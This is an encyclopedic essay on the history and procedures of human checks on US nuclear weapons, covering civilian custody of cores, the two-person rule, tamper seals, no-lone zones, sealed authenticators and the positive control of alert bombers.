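# The two-person rule and other human checks on nuclear weapons

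## Why nuclear weapons needed checks on the people who handled them

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present for any access to or action on a nuclear weapon, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. It is one of several procedures that nuclear-armed states have adopted since the late 1950s to keep a weapon from exploding by accident or without orders. Crews compare an incoming order with a sealed code before they obey it, and two officers must turn separate keys to launch a missile. Coded locks on some weapons prevent arming until someone enters the right code. Under dual-key arrangements, two governments must both act before a weapon can fire. The armed forces also vet the people who do nuclear work, monitor them, and remove those they come to doubt.

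For roughly the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States had few rules for checking the people who handled its nuclear weapons. Instead, it stored its bombs in pieces and gave civilians custody of the most important piece.

### The core and its custodian

A nuclear explosion needs a core of plutonium or enriched uranium. In most designs, ordinary high explosive around the core squeezes it until a chain reaction runs through it. In the early American bombs of this type, the core was a separate component that technicians inserted only shortly before use. Without its core, a bomb could burn or its explosive could go off without causing a nuclear explosion. In February 1950, the crew of a B-36 bomber with mechanical trouble dropped their bomb into the Pacific off British Columbia and bailed out. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory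 responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, counts four similar cases that year and more than 30 accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960. He credits the removable core with ruling out a nuclear detonation in the early accidents.

The core also had a separate owner, the Atomic Energy Commission, a new body of five civilians. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put it in charge of the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons, though the President could transfer any of these functions to the military. Custody means physical possession of a weapon and responsibility for it. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once top-secret account, military representatives in May 1948 took custody to cover six duties: accounting for weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for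 training and for scientific study.

Authority to order a weapon's use was separate from custody and was not on that list. It belonged to the President. A set of concepts that President Truman approved in September 1952 covered the two in separate paragraphs. The President would decide on use and set its conditions, and the Department of Defense would hold certain stocks subject to that decision. A soldier guarding a storage bunker thus has a share in custody but no authority to order a weapon's use.

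The services wanted custody of the bombs from the start. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the armed forces with the Commission, wrote that the forces could be ready to use the bombs only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the bombs too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In July 1948, with Berlin under Soviet blockade, Truman refused Defense Secretary James Forrestal's request for a transfer. He called custody a "proper function of the civil authorities", and wrote in a letter that August that custody and weapons research belonged close together.

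The refusal wore away in stages. In the summer of 1950, after war broke out in Korea, Truman let the services store non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, while the Commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to fly out. In April 1951 he released a small number of cores, which went to Guam in June. President Eisenhower agreed in 1953 to send out cores to match the non-nuclear parts in places where the United States alone could decide. In 1955 he left the lower-yield weapons that the services had dispersed to their bases in military custody, but kept every weapon above 600 kilotons with the Commission, even when it sat on a military base. (The Hiroshima bomb released roughly 15 kilotons.)

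At those bases one organization now checked another. Under the procedures of September 1955, nobody could put a core into a high-yield weapon unless a Commission custodian was present and approved. Within months the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that the arrangement hurt readiness, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the Commission that it served no real purpose. In April 1956 Eisenhower agreed that all the Commission's finished weapons would pass to the services automatically once a senior commander declared a defense emergency. In February 1957 he had military officers take over as the Commission's custodians wherever the services had dispersed these weapons, so one officer was checking another for a civilian agency that was no longer present. In February 1959 he ended this check too by directing the Commission to hand over all dispersed weapons,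 which left it with only a reserve at storage sites.

### Sealed weapons on alert

In the same years, designers did away with the separate core. From the late 1950s, factories built "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material already inside its shell of explosive. Weaver lists two gains, safer work for the people handling the weapons and greater readiness. Wilson's 1956 correspondence with the Commission shows why readiness mattered so much. If a crew had loaded a high-yield bomb without its core, they had to unload the bomb to install one, and an aircraft that escaped an endangered base with an incomplete bomb had to land before it could strike. Sealed bombs removed the need for either step, but they also meant that a custodian could no longer withhold the core.

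For a time, the Navy used a substitute on its ships, where the local commander held a removable component of each weapon until the decision to fire. The Navy thought the delay this caused was intolerable for missiles launched from submarines.

Sealed weapons then went to more places and were kept ready for use at shorter notice. The Joint Chiefs had argued in 1955 that the weapons had to be at the bases before a war began, because commanders planned to use most of them in the first few days. They had also argued that a scattered stockpile would be harder to destroy. By early 1960 NATO's supreme commander had authorized two aircraft per squadron to stand ready at 15 minutes' notice in the allied air forces he judged capable of it. The American bomber force kept B-52s in the air around the clock with weapons aboard.

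Storing the cores apart from the bombs had guarded against several dangers. A bomb without its core could not produce a nuclear explosion if it burned. An officer who wanted to use one without orders needed a core, and civilians held the cores. Assembling the weapon also took time, which gave leaders a chance to discover that an alarm was false. By 1960 the services had complete weapons and the aircraft, missiles and crews to deliver them, all under one command, so each danger now needed its own safeguard.

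### Three kinds of error

An accidental detonation is an unintended explosion caused by fire, impact, a fault or a handling error. The United States came close to one on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell out. In 2021 the Energy Department released two Sandia reports on the crash that were far more detailed than earlier releases, and the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reposted them with a commentary. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented the detonation. The Sandia engineer Parker Jones, who reviewed the case in 1969, had a low opinion of that switch. Weaver reports that crews had flown other weapons with the switch already enabled, because of shorted wires or human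 error, and that a crew member could enable one by bumping the control or playing with it out of boredom.

Unauthorized use means firing or detonating a weapon without an order from the person entitled to give one. Nobody is known to have done it, but a safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile with three warheads, showed that a knowledgeable crew member had the technical means to launch one without orders. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission judged the Navy's first remedy too weak, and the Navy eventually had to change equipment and procedures across the fleet at a cost of millions of dollars.

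In a mistaken launch, the order is genuine but the information behind it is false. For example, a warning computer could wrongly report incoming missiles, the President could believe the report and order a strike in reply, and every crew could verify the order and carry it out as trained. No state has launched nuclear weapons this way. Checks on crews do not protect against this kind of launch, because a second officer who examines the order can establish only that it is real.

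In an October 1961 report, Sandia's engineers sorted the dangers into four causes: spontaneous equipment malfunctions, equipment failures brought on by the surroundings, accidental human actions, and deliberate unauthorized ones. The first three can lead to accidental detonation and the fourth to unauthorized use. None of the four covers a false warning, where the danger begins with a leader's mistaken belief about the enemy.

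### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when their use is properly ordered and never work otherwise. Feaver (1992) called this the always/never problem in *Guarding the Guardians*, a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, and restated it for the Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017). If an adversary thinks a surprise attack could leave the arsenal unusable, it has a reason to strike first, and early. But a single unintended detonation might set off an escalation that nobody could stop.

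Nuclear weapons must be ready for use in war but must not be used by mistake, and measures that serve one of these demands can harm the other. Commanders who hold authority to fire in advance can answer an attack that kills the leadership, but they might also fire in confusion. Eisenhower accepted some of that risk in 1956, when he gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States. Safety devices carry a different risk, because each is one more part that can fail in war. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers proposed fitting missile warheads with environmental sensing devices, switches meant to close only when a weapon undergoes the acceleration or pressure of a real flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warhead less reliable.

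The services and the civilian authorities tended to fear different failures. General Kenneth Nichols, who put the services' case in 1948, wanted a chain of command running "straight and clean" from the President to the fighting units. He worried that a weapon might not arrive, writing that where two masters controlled one function there was "room for failure to act". When Truman was asked in 1952 to approve storage in more countries, he did not feel justified in "widening the area of risk". The Joint Chiefs answered that storing complete weapons abroad carried no greater military risks than the country already accepted for its troops and other equipment there.

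The Army tried to calculate how often accidental nuclear detonations would be acceptable. In a 1955 study, known publicly through a 1957 military report, its weapons office matched each major American disaster of the previous 50 years to a nuclear yield that would do similar harm. It inferred that since the nation had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental detonations at the same rate. For peacetime, it proposed accepting one accident in 100,000 years for weapons above 10 megatons, one in 125 years for those of 1 to 10 kilotons, and one in 20 years for those of 0.1 to 1 kiloton. Each figure covered all the weapons in its class combined.

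Hellman, a Stanford engineer, reconstructs the arithmetic behind the Army's proposed limits on accidental explosions in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. The area that an explosion devastates grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb with a tenth of the yield may go off about 4.6 times as often for the same expected harm. The smallest weapons were therefore allowed the highest rate, one accident in 20 years. At that rate, the chance of a decade without an accident is *e* to the power −0.5, or about 61 percent, so the Army was proposing to tolerate roughly a two-in-five chance of at least one small accidental nuclear explosion every ten years. Hellman finds the work careless. About 500 Americans a year died in natural disasters, so the rate for the largest bombs makes sense only if a single one killed 50 million people.

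The 1957 military staff report noted that people accept an earthquake as unavoidable but would blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists for a nuclear accident. For wartime, it suggested a looser standard that would allow any accident rate that did not significantly hamper operations.

Both sides included civilians and military officers. Civilian defense secretaries argued the services' case. The Commission's own staff favored handing over the non-nuclear parts in 1950, and a year later the Joint Chiefs rejected as "untimely" a proposal to transfer enough cores to match the non-nuclear parts already abroad. Responsibility explains these positions better than rank does, since those who would have to fight with the weapons gave more weight to "always". The balance also varies between countries. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command,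 control and communications) points out that some states cannot risk having a force that fails in the worst case, and these states may loosen their controls as a crisis deepens.

### Devices and procedures

Engineers addressed the "never" demand with devices. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, set the standard that still applies. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a million in an accident, or one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. To meet this standard, Sandia's designers put the detonators behind barriers that block stray electricity and let through only arming signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. They also designed vital parts to fail harmlessly in a fire before the barriers fail.

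Such devices protect a weapon against fire and impact. They do much less against a trained person with access to it, who may be able to send the signals the weapon is built to accept. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had examined that danger in 1958, and Sandia's 1961 report also addressed it. William Stevens, who led the completion of the report, worried that military manuals explained the weapons thoroughly enough to teach a wrongdoer, and he wanted fewer copies with less detail. The report's main remedies were a two-man rule, under which no one would have access to a weapon alone, and coded controls, the forerunners of today's permissive action links. The two-person rule, order codes, launch keys and personnel vetting, which are the subject here, all work by constraining people.

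Some Air Force officers objected to the idea that their personnel needed such checks. When Sandia staff described their sensing devices as "goofproofers" that protected against handlers' mistakes, the officers replied bluntly that they had no "goof off" personnel.

Feaver told the Senate that reviews of nuclear command had more often found problems with the rules and the people than with the hardware. He also described a "paradox of control": the harder senior commanders push restrictions, the more reason subordinates have to find ways around them, and the commanders may never find out. He still wants people in the system. A system that launches without them has been technically possible for decades, but every generation of leaders has thought the idea foolhardy, because people can catch errors as well as make them.

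## How the two-person rule began and what it requires

The 1958 RAND study was a research memorandum by Fred Iklé, a sociologist who later became an under secretary of defense. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, calls it a key document in the history of American nuclear safety and part of a broader discussion at the time. Iklé proposed locks on the weapons and more of the environmental sensors that Sandia's engineers were also promoting. Wellerstein does not mention a requirement for a second person among the proposals.

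Iklé later claimed credit for that idea too, in an account reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005). Until 1957, he wrote, American nuclear weapons had no safety locks, and a single airman might sometimes have had access to one and could have set it off. Iklé recalled recommending that two people always be in charge of critical controls and that the services install coded locks on weapons and missiles. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon. General Curtis LeMay, by then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, heard of the study and, in Iklé's words, "commanded a blizzard of actions to implement every one of the recommendations".

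### Dating the rule

This account cannot be entirely right. Iklé dated the end of one-person access to 1957, but his memorandum is from October 15, 1958. If the year is correct, his advice did not bring about the change. His claim about the locks is also too strong. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) still described coded switches inside bombs and warheads as a measure that would improve control if the services adopted it.

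The Sandia report is better evidence for the two-person rule because it treats the rule as existing practice. It lists the rule with other procedures that limited human error: wires and seals on critical switches, authentication by more than one man before anyone committed a weapon, and strict regulations on maintenance and handling. So the rule was in force somewhere in the American services by October 1961.

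It is harder to say how much earlier the two-person rule began. Under a similar requirement from 1955, a custodian had to be present and approve before anyone put a core into a high-yield weapon. But the custodian's job was to protect the Commission's control of the core, and the check covered only that step, whereas the two-person rule covers all access to a weapon for any purpose.

The services also had their own reasons to stop people from working on weapons alone. By February 1959 the weapons laboratories had been taking part in safety reviews of weapon systems for about two years, so the discussion had started well before Iklé's memorandum. The Strategic Air Command, which operated the American bomber force, emphasized standardized procedures. In *The SAC Mentality*, Deaile (2007) traces this habit to the experience of the command's leaders in the Second World War, and writes that the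 command did not tolerate mistakes with nuclear weapons after 1957, when it began keeping aircraft ready to launch within 15 minutes. LeMay had led the command for most of the preceding decade, and a proposal to put two people on every critical control would have suited its methods.

On December 1, 1964, William Howard, a Pentagon official, briefed the Gilpatric Committee, a panel that advised President Johnson on the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Rizzuto (2018), Howard described a process in which two teams managed the codes for permissive action links, the coded locks on weapons (*DDRS, Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee by William J. Howard*). By then the Pentagon was applying the principle of the two-person rule to the codes as well as to the weapons. Howard also listed four safety standards, which called for "positive measures" to (1) prevent a nuclear yield in an accident,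 (2) prevent deliberate arming or firing without proper orders, (3) prevent inadvertent arming or firing, and (4) ensure adequate security. The Air Force still uses these standards with small changes of wording. The two-person rule is one of the measures that serve the second and third.

Neither Howard's briefing nor any later account establishes when the rule began. *Two-man rule*, a short primer (Wellerstein, 2018), lists the rule's history among the things still to be added. Most likely, the services adopted the rule piece by piece between about 1957 and 1961, as sealed weapons went on alert, and Iklé's memorandum encouraged its adoption. Iklé's claim to have originated the rule rests on his own recollection nearly half a century later.

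### The qualified second person

The U.S. Air Force calls the rule the "two-person concept" and has set it out in a series of regulations. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (1993), numbered Air Force Instruction 91-104, replaced a regulation of August 1992. ("Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together.) The last edition under that number was *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). The service then merged it into a longer instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it revised in 2022. This instruction was still in force in February 2026, when Spangdahlem Air Base's *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026) required American units that support nuclear missions at allied bases to comply with its chapter on the two-person concept.

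Under both the 2013 and the 2020 text, a team consists of at least two people, and each of them must:

- hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, the system for screening, watching and removing people with nuclear duties (the 2020 text uses its newer name, the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program);
- know the surety requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly;
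- have completed nuclear surety training;
- have been designated to perform the task.

The 2020 text adds that the commander must authorize the members and their supervisor must verify that they meet these conditions.

The two-person rule requires each person to be able to detect a wrong act, not just to be present. The Sandia report gives examples of the errors that worried its engineers: someone troubleshoots a defective weapon with improvised equipment, connects a cable wrongly, or operates a switch by brushing against it. A guard with no technical training would notice a colleague attacking a weapon with a hammer, but he would probably see nothing wrong with a cable in the wrong socket. The second person has to recognize the error and object before the next step makes it dangerous, which is why the rule requires prompt detection. *Two Person Rule*, an Army course text for military police,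 applies the rule to chemical as well as nuclear weapons and also requires each person to be able to recognize incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task at hand.

The Air Force prepares people for this with instructor-led training before they start and again every 15 months. Trainees then take a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, drawn at random from an approved bank, and need 80 percent to pass. Anyone who fails must take remedial training and pass a different test before performing nuclear duties. Mandatory topics include the two-person concept, security requirements, mishap reporting and the weapon system's safety rules.

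Two people who both have only interim certification may not form a two-person team. Guards who control entry to a restricted area may not form a team with someone inside it, although the two-person concept applies to them as well. The 2020 text also bars people with Sigma 14 access from any team that could get at a weapon. Sigma 14 is an Energy Department category for information about how weapons might be vulnerable to deliberate unauthorized detonation, so the ban separates that knowledge from physical access.

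A person who does not qualify may enter to do a specific job, such as repairing the building, but only if a complete two-person team escorts them. In 2013 the Air Force wrote that escorts "should" be able to detect incorrect acts, and in 2020 it changed "should" to "must".

The rule does not apply everywhere a weapon goes. A person with interim certification may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may. With no second person in the cockpit, the Air Force has to rely on its vetting of the pilot and on the weapon's locks and safety devices.

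### No-lone zones and violations

A no-lone zone is an area that nobody may enter or occupy alone. Each unit with a nuclear mission identifies its own zones, marks them at the entry points inside the facility and limits entry to authorized people. The 2020 text forbids exterior signs showing which buildings, aircraft or areas require two people, presumably because they would show intruders where the weapons are. A zone can also surround an aircraft. When the Air Force moves weapons by air, couriers make sure the host base has set one up.

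The rule applies to complete weapons, weapon systems and "critical components", the parts that the Air Force designates as needing special certification and control. Some of these components, such as certain devices that handle codes, may need two-person control from production until destruction. When no team is present, a unit can store components in a vault that no one can open alone, because its entrance has two padlocks or a lock that needs two separate combinations. Alternatively, it can protect them with approved tamper indicators, which show whether anyone has had access to the inside.

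A violation occurs if somebody alone inside such a zone could have tampered with or damaged a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, even if that person touched nothing. Investigators therefore do not have to prove what someone did or intended while nobody was looking. A momentary breach of a zone is not a violation if nobody could have performed a wrong act during it. Team members may lose sight of each other briefly if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. In a team of more than two, one person may go into a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where that person is and why.

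Anyone who detects a violation must report it. In the 2013 edition, the Air Force warned that military personnel who broke the rule's mandatory provisions would violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers failure to obey orders and regulations, and could also face administrative discipline. If a unit has stored or maintained a critical component improperly, the component must be decertified unless an investigation positively rules out tampering.

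The Air Force allows three kinds of deviation from the two-person rule. The safety rules for a particular weapon system may authorize one. Crews may also deviate in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency. The 2020 text adds a narrow exception for maintenance at missile launch control centers. Once crews have removed all critical components, one qualified person may monitor a certain door alone, because two combination locks secure the entrance and no individual may know both combinations. Dividing the combinations replaces the second observer. The two launch keys that a missile crew must turn together also divide control between people.

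### One maintenance task, step by step

Suppose two technicians have to open a sealed cover on an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, do some work behind it and close it again. A real job would follow a technical order with its own detailed steps, but the general rules apply throughout.

Before the work starts, the supervisor confirms that both technicians meet the five conditions for this task. Both then receive a briefing on the operation, the no-lone zones, the location of the weapons and critical components, radiation, emergencies and the two-person concept. If a third person must come along, such as an electrician without nuclear certification, they receive a visitor's briefing and the two technicians escort them. The entry controllers let the group in but are not part of the team.

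At the aircraft, the technicians check the seal first. It may be a piece of soft metal crimped around a safety wire with a die that leaves a distinctive mark, or a self-locking device with a serial number. A broken or altered seal may mean that someone has had access to the system. The unit then keeps control of the system, investigates, reports a mishap and checks that the weapon system is sound before anyone reseals it.

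If the seal is intact and the command's procedures allow this team to remove it, the technicians do so and begin work. They must follow exactly the written steps that the Air Force classes as nuclear surety procedures. If the technician with the tools reaches for the wrong connector, his colleague, who knows the task and can see the error, must take "immediate, positive steps" to stop it. Afterwards they report the deviation to their supervisor. Neither edition makes an exception for rank, so a junior technician has the same duty toward a senior one.

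Halfway through the job, one technician feels ill and has to leave. The other may not keep working or guard the open panel alone. The team is responsible until authorized people relieve it or it has secured the weapon, so either another qualified person must arrive before the sick technician leaves, or the two must secure the aircraft and leave together.

When the work is finished, the technicians fit a new seal and immediately check it. Only a two-person team may install seals, and the people who store and account for the seals may not install them. The technicians also destroy the distinctive mark on the old soft-metal seal. Without these precautions, someone could open a cover and reseal it without anyone noticing. Seals provide evidence of whether a cover was opened when nobody was there to watch.

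At the allied bases that Spangdahlem supports, a unit safety representative also checks the team itself. The representative must observe at least one technical operation every quarter, on real or training weapons, and must also make spot inspections of areas involved in nuclear surety.

### What the rule assumes

In 2013 the Air Force wrote that the two-person concept was designed "to make sure that a lone individual cannot perform" a wrong act. The 2020 text instead describes the concept as a way to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one. The later wording is closer to what a second person can achieve. He may notice a wrong act and be able to stop it, but the rule cannot guarantee either.

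Both people have to be competent. The Air Force does the most to ensure this, through training, tests and a requirement that each person know the particular task. But someone can pass a 20-question test with four wrong answers, and a general test cannot show whether a technician will recognize an unusual fault on a particular day. If both people have learned the same mistaken procedure, neither will notice the mistake.

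Both people also have to stay attentive. A supervisor can check a certificate before the job, but not whether the second technician will still be watching in the third hour of a familiar task. Quarterly observation helps only a little, because people tend to be more careful when a safety officer is in the room.

The rule also assumes that the two people are not conspiring. Both editions define the threat as a *lone* individual, which excludes two people who agree to do something wrong. Sandia's engineers saw this problem in 1961, when they thought that the procedures then in use worked well against accidents but were not necessarily as effective against deliberate attempts by an individual or a group to set off a weapon. Against collusion, the Air Force has to depend on people and barriers outside the pair: personnel screening, separate entry controllers, separate custodians for the seals,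 and codes that the team does not hold.

Two honest and competent people can also make the same mistake. The Sandia report lists several routes to an unauthorized detonation, including enemy sabotage, a psychotic act, the seizure of weapons stationed with allied forces, and a crew that uses its weapon because of faulty local intelligence or because it misjudges a nearby nuclear accident. In the last case, nobody has to be disloyal, careless or ill. Both crew members have the same bad information, so the second may well agree with the first. To prevent deliberate unauthorized acts, the engineers preferred a remotely operated coded switch, so that the people beside the weapon, however many, could not arm it on their own judgment.

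## Authentication codes: how a crew knows that an order is genuine

Crews that may not use a nuclear weapon on their own judgment need a way to recognize a genuine order to use it. A message that reaches a missile crew could come from the Pentagon, from an enemy with a transmitter, or from an exercise that someone has mistaken for the real thing. American forces tell these apart with codes that the sender and receiver both hold in advance.

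A matching code is good evidence that a message came from the right source, but only partial evidence that the sender was entitled to send it. It does not show whether the order is wise or lawful.

### Confirming the president's identity

A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a satchel that holds the war plans. The president also has the "biscuit", a card with codes that identify him. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s who later studied nuclear command at Princeton, describes the procedure in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Officers in the Pentagon's war room listen while the president confers with his advisers. Once he chooses an option, they ask him to prove his identity with the code on his card, which takes a few seconds. If the codes match, they prepare the launch order. A one-star officer heads the war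 room team, but the ranking person on duty is normally a colonel.

The challenge tests only the president's identity, and the officer who issues it has no say in the decision. Published accounts disagree about whether anyone else confirms the order. *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a Brookings reference sheet, says that the defense secretary or another official generally verifies that the order came from the president. Blair calls this role for the secretary a common misconception. He suspects that it stems from a 1986 law under which the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the military commanders, unless the president directs otherwise.

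Blair is probably right about the procedure. In 2017 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the secretary to confirm that any order to use nuclear weapons came from the president, which would add nothing if the secretary already had to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) likewise describes the president's advisers as required to transmit and carry out his order once they have given their advice.

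### The emergency action message

The war room turns the president's decision into an emergency action message. *Emergency Action Procedures* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1979) uses this term for a series of messages that carry urgent orders, authorizations and information, so not every one is an order to fire. A launch order identifies the war plan and the time to strike, and it contains an authentication code and a code that unlocks the weapons.

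All this takes up about half the length of a tweet, according to *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020). Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain, explains this brevity in an article for the Naval Submarine League. The president might have time to approve only one message before an attack destroyed the command system, so that message has to direct every part of the American response without ambiguity.

The war room sends the order directly to the submarine, bomber and missile crews and, at the same time, to the other command posts. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, then retransmits it. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He does not say what code the message carried or how the crews responded. A practice code should not match a live authenticator, so the crews would presumably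 catch such a mistake when they checked the code.

Little is public about how the people at each relay check one another. The Joint Chiefs' procedures include a chapter on authentication and codes, but government censors deleted its contents before releasing the document. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the Pentagon is replacing many parts of the command network, which by some estimates has 250 separate systems. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires that the use of artificial intelligence not undermine the authentication of command communications.

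### Opening the sealed authenticator

A sealed authenticator is a code inside a closed cover, which the crew receives long before any order. The command centers hold the matching code and put it in the launch order. When an order arrives, the crew opens the cover and compares the two codes. While the seal is intact, nobody in the crew can have read the code, so nobody there could have forged a matching order.

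On a ballistic missile submarine, the authenticators are kept in a safe that no one may open alone. Lyman writes that until October 1997 an order had to pass four tests: its format had to be exact, every part had to decode properly, the authenticator had to match "bit for bit", and the message had to make sense in the circumstances. The captain then announced the release of nuclear weapons over the ship's loudspeakers, and the executive officer made a similar announcement on a separate telephone circuit. The missile crew had to hear both before complying. The officers use different words for exercises and test launches, so a crew never hears the real announcement in a drill.

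The last of Lyman's four tests leaves some room for judgment, because an order to destroy another country would look strange outside a crisis, even with a valid code. Blair writes that if a launch order arrived without the alert level first being raised, submarine crews would surface to confirm that it was valid. Missile crews have much less time. In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, they get about two minutes to authenticate the order, set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals. He and his crewmate practiced until they could do it all by heart.

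Since October 1997, an order to a submarine has included a second proof that it is genuine. The captain's key, which is needed to launch, is now kept in a safe, and the crew must work out the combination from a code in the message. If the safe opens, the message almost certainly came from someone who held that code. Separate organizations create the two codes and distribute them by separate routes. Only the top command posts hold both, so they are the only places where a single failure could compromise the two codes.

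Public descriptions of the Minuteman II missile put the check at the start of the launch sequence. In the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, an alarm sounds, and the two officers hear a coded message over a speaker and verify it before they unlock a small red safe that holds the launch keys. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the same sequence and says the whole launch took less than five minutes. Blair remembered opening the safe first. When a message told him and his crewmate to prepare for launch in 1973, they immediately took out both the keys and the codes for authenticating any order that might follow. His version makes more sense if the safe held both, because a crew needs the codes before it can check an order.

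Until 1977, according to Blair (2015), no technical obstacle prevented a Minuteman crew from launching without a valid order. A sealed authenticator let two loyal officers check whether an order was genuine, but it could not stop disloyal officers from launching without one. The Air Force later relied on code locks to prevent that.

A crew can also fail in the opposite way, by missing or rejecting a genuine order. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes a Strategic Command measure for this, the probability that crews receive a valid emergency action message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. This is the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. Every extra test in the authentication procedure makes a false order less likely to succeed, but it also gives a tired crew another chance to wrongly reject a real one.

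### Positive control of the bombers

The Strategic Air Command's bombers on 15-minute alert posed a special problem. A commander who waited until he was certain of an attack could lose his aircraft on the runway, but sending them toward the Soviet Union because of an unclear radar track could start a war by mistake.

The command's answer was "positive control". The official history *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) dates it to 1954 to 1960. One order sent the bombers to a point well short of their targets, and they could go further only after the crew received and authenticated a second order. A crew that received no second order had to turn back. *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a Time magazine report from the period, described alert crews taking off because of unidentified shapes on a radar screen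 and flying toward their targets through a "Fail Safe point" that changed with every mission.

The procedure got its name because a bomber went home if its radio failed or a message got lost. Its main purpose was to keep a false warning from setting off an attack. Such a warning could put hundreds of aircraft in the air, but leaders still had time to discover the error before ordering any bomber on to its target.

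The best evidence of how this worked is a September 1964 checklist from an Air Force wing in Kansas that operated reconnaissance aircraft and Atlas missiles. The National Security Archive's *Declassification of Red Dot "Emergency War Orders" from 1964* explains the checklist's two types of messages. "Blue Dot" messages covered preparation, such as a change in alert level. A crew might run to its bomber, start the engines while decoding the broadcast, and shut them down on learning that it only had to wait in readiness.

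"Red Dot" messages were for a war that was imminent or under way. Red Dot 1 launched the bombers on daily alert. Red Dot 2 launched those the command had recently made ready, and Red Dot 3 launched everything, including a reserve. Under these three messages, bombers could fly no farther than their positive control points, where they would circle and wait. Only Red Dot 4 sent them on to their targets.

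Red Dot 4 also launched the intercontinental missiles, which had no equivalent of the waiting point and could not be recalled after launch. If the Soviet Union attacked without warning, the command could send Red Dot 4 immediately, and the bombers would fly straight to their targets without needing a further message. A single order, based on whatever information was then available, would commit the entire force.

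Positive control could also fail in a real war. If an attack destroyed the command posts after the bombers took off, the second order might never come, and the surviving bombers would fly home. Blair, who later worked in support of the command's airborne headquarters, doubted that such a system could survive an attack for long. That risk was one reason for giving senior officers authority to order a strike themselves.

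It is less clear whether anyone could stop a bomber that had already received its second order. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, an insane general sends his bombers to attack and nobody else can recall them. The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018) presents this as close to real practice, but Blair told the magazine that sealed codes for a termination order had existed for much of the 1960s and afterward. The 1964 checklist gives his claim some support, since the Archive thinks that Red Dot 7 may have been an order to terminate the strike. Blair served later, so his account of the early 1960s is not firsthand.

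After *Dr. Strangelove* and the novel *Fail-Safe* came out, the Air Force made a film to show that the president controlled the bombers and that an unauthorized launch would be difficult. The Air Force never showed it to the public, and the National Security Archive, which has since released it, does not know why.

### Entitlement, wisdom and law

Crews check an order against sealed authenticators, which, Blair writes, "have always resided strictly in military hands". The president's card does not contain these codes. A match therefore shows that the order came from a command post with access to the codes, and the crew has to assume that the president authorized it.

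Lyman is more confident. He describes a matching authenticator as the president's own authentication, and he thinks the system gives crews absolute assurance that an order was authorized at the highest level. He is describing the system as it is meant to work, in which the war room sends nothing until the president has identified himself, but the crew cannot observe that step.

The gap between a valid code and an authorized order was widest when presidents delegated their authority. According to Blair, every president from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed senior officers to order nuclear strikes if an enemy had attacked with nuclear weapons and the leadership was dead or out of reach. These officers needed working codes, so an order from one of them would have passed the crew's test whether or not those conditions were met. Blair learned from retired generals, and former Defense Secretary William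 Perry confirmed, that the Clinton administration withdrew most of this authority in about 1993, but the codes stayed in place.

The 1973 message that sent Blair to his safe around midnight was authentic, but he and the other officer in Montana had no idea who had made the decision behind it. The message raised American forces to their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis, because officials feared that Soviet troops would intervene in the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. President Nixon had gone to bed, and Blair says that a small group including Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger made the decision. Blair regards this as a seizure of command. That is not so clear, since this was an alert and not an order to fire, and the Joint Chiefs' 1979 procedures name the defense secretary alongside the president as one of the two National Command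 Authorities.

An authentication code cannot show whether an order is wise. The message contains a plan and a time but no reasons, so a crew cannot tell whether the order was prompted by a real attack or a false warning.

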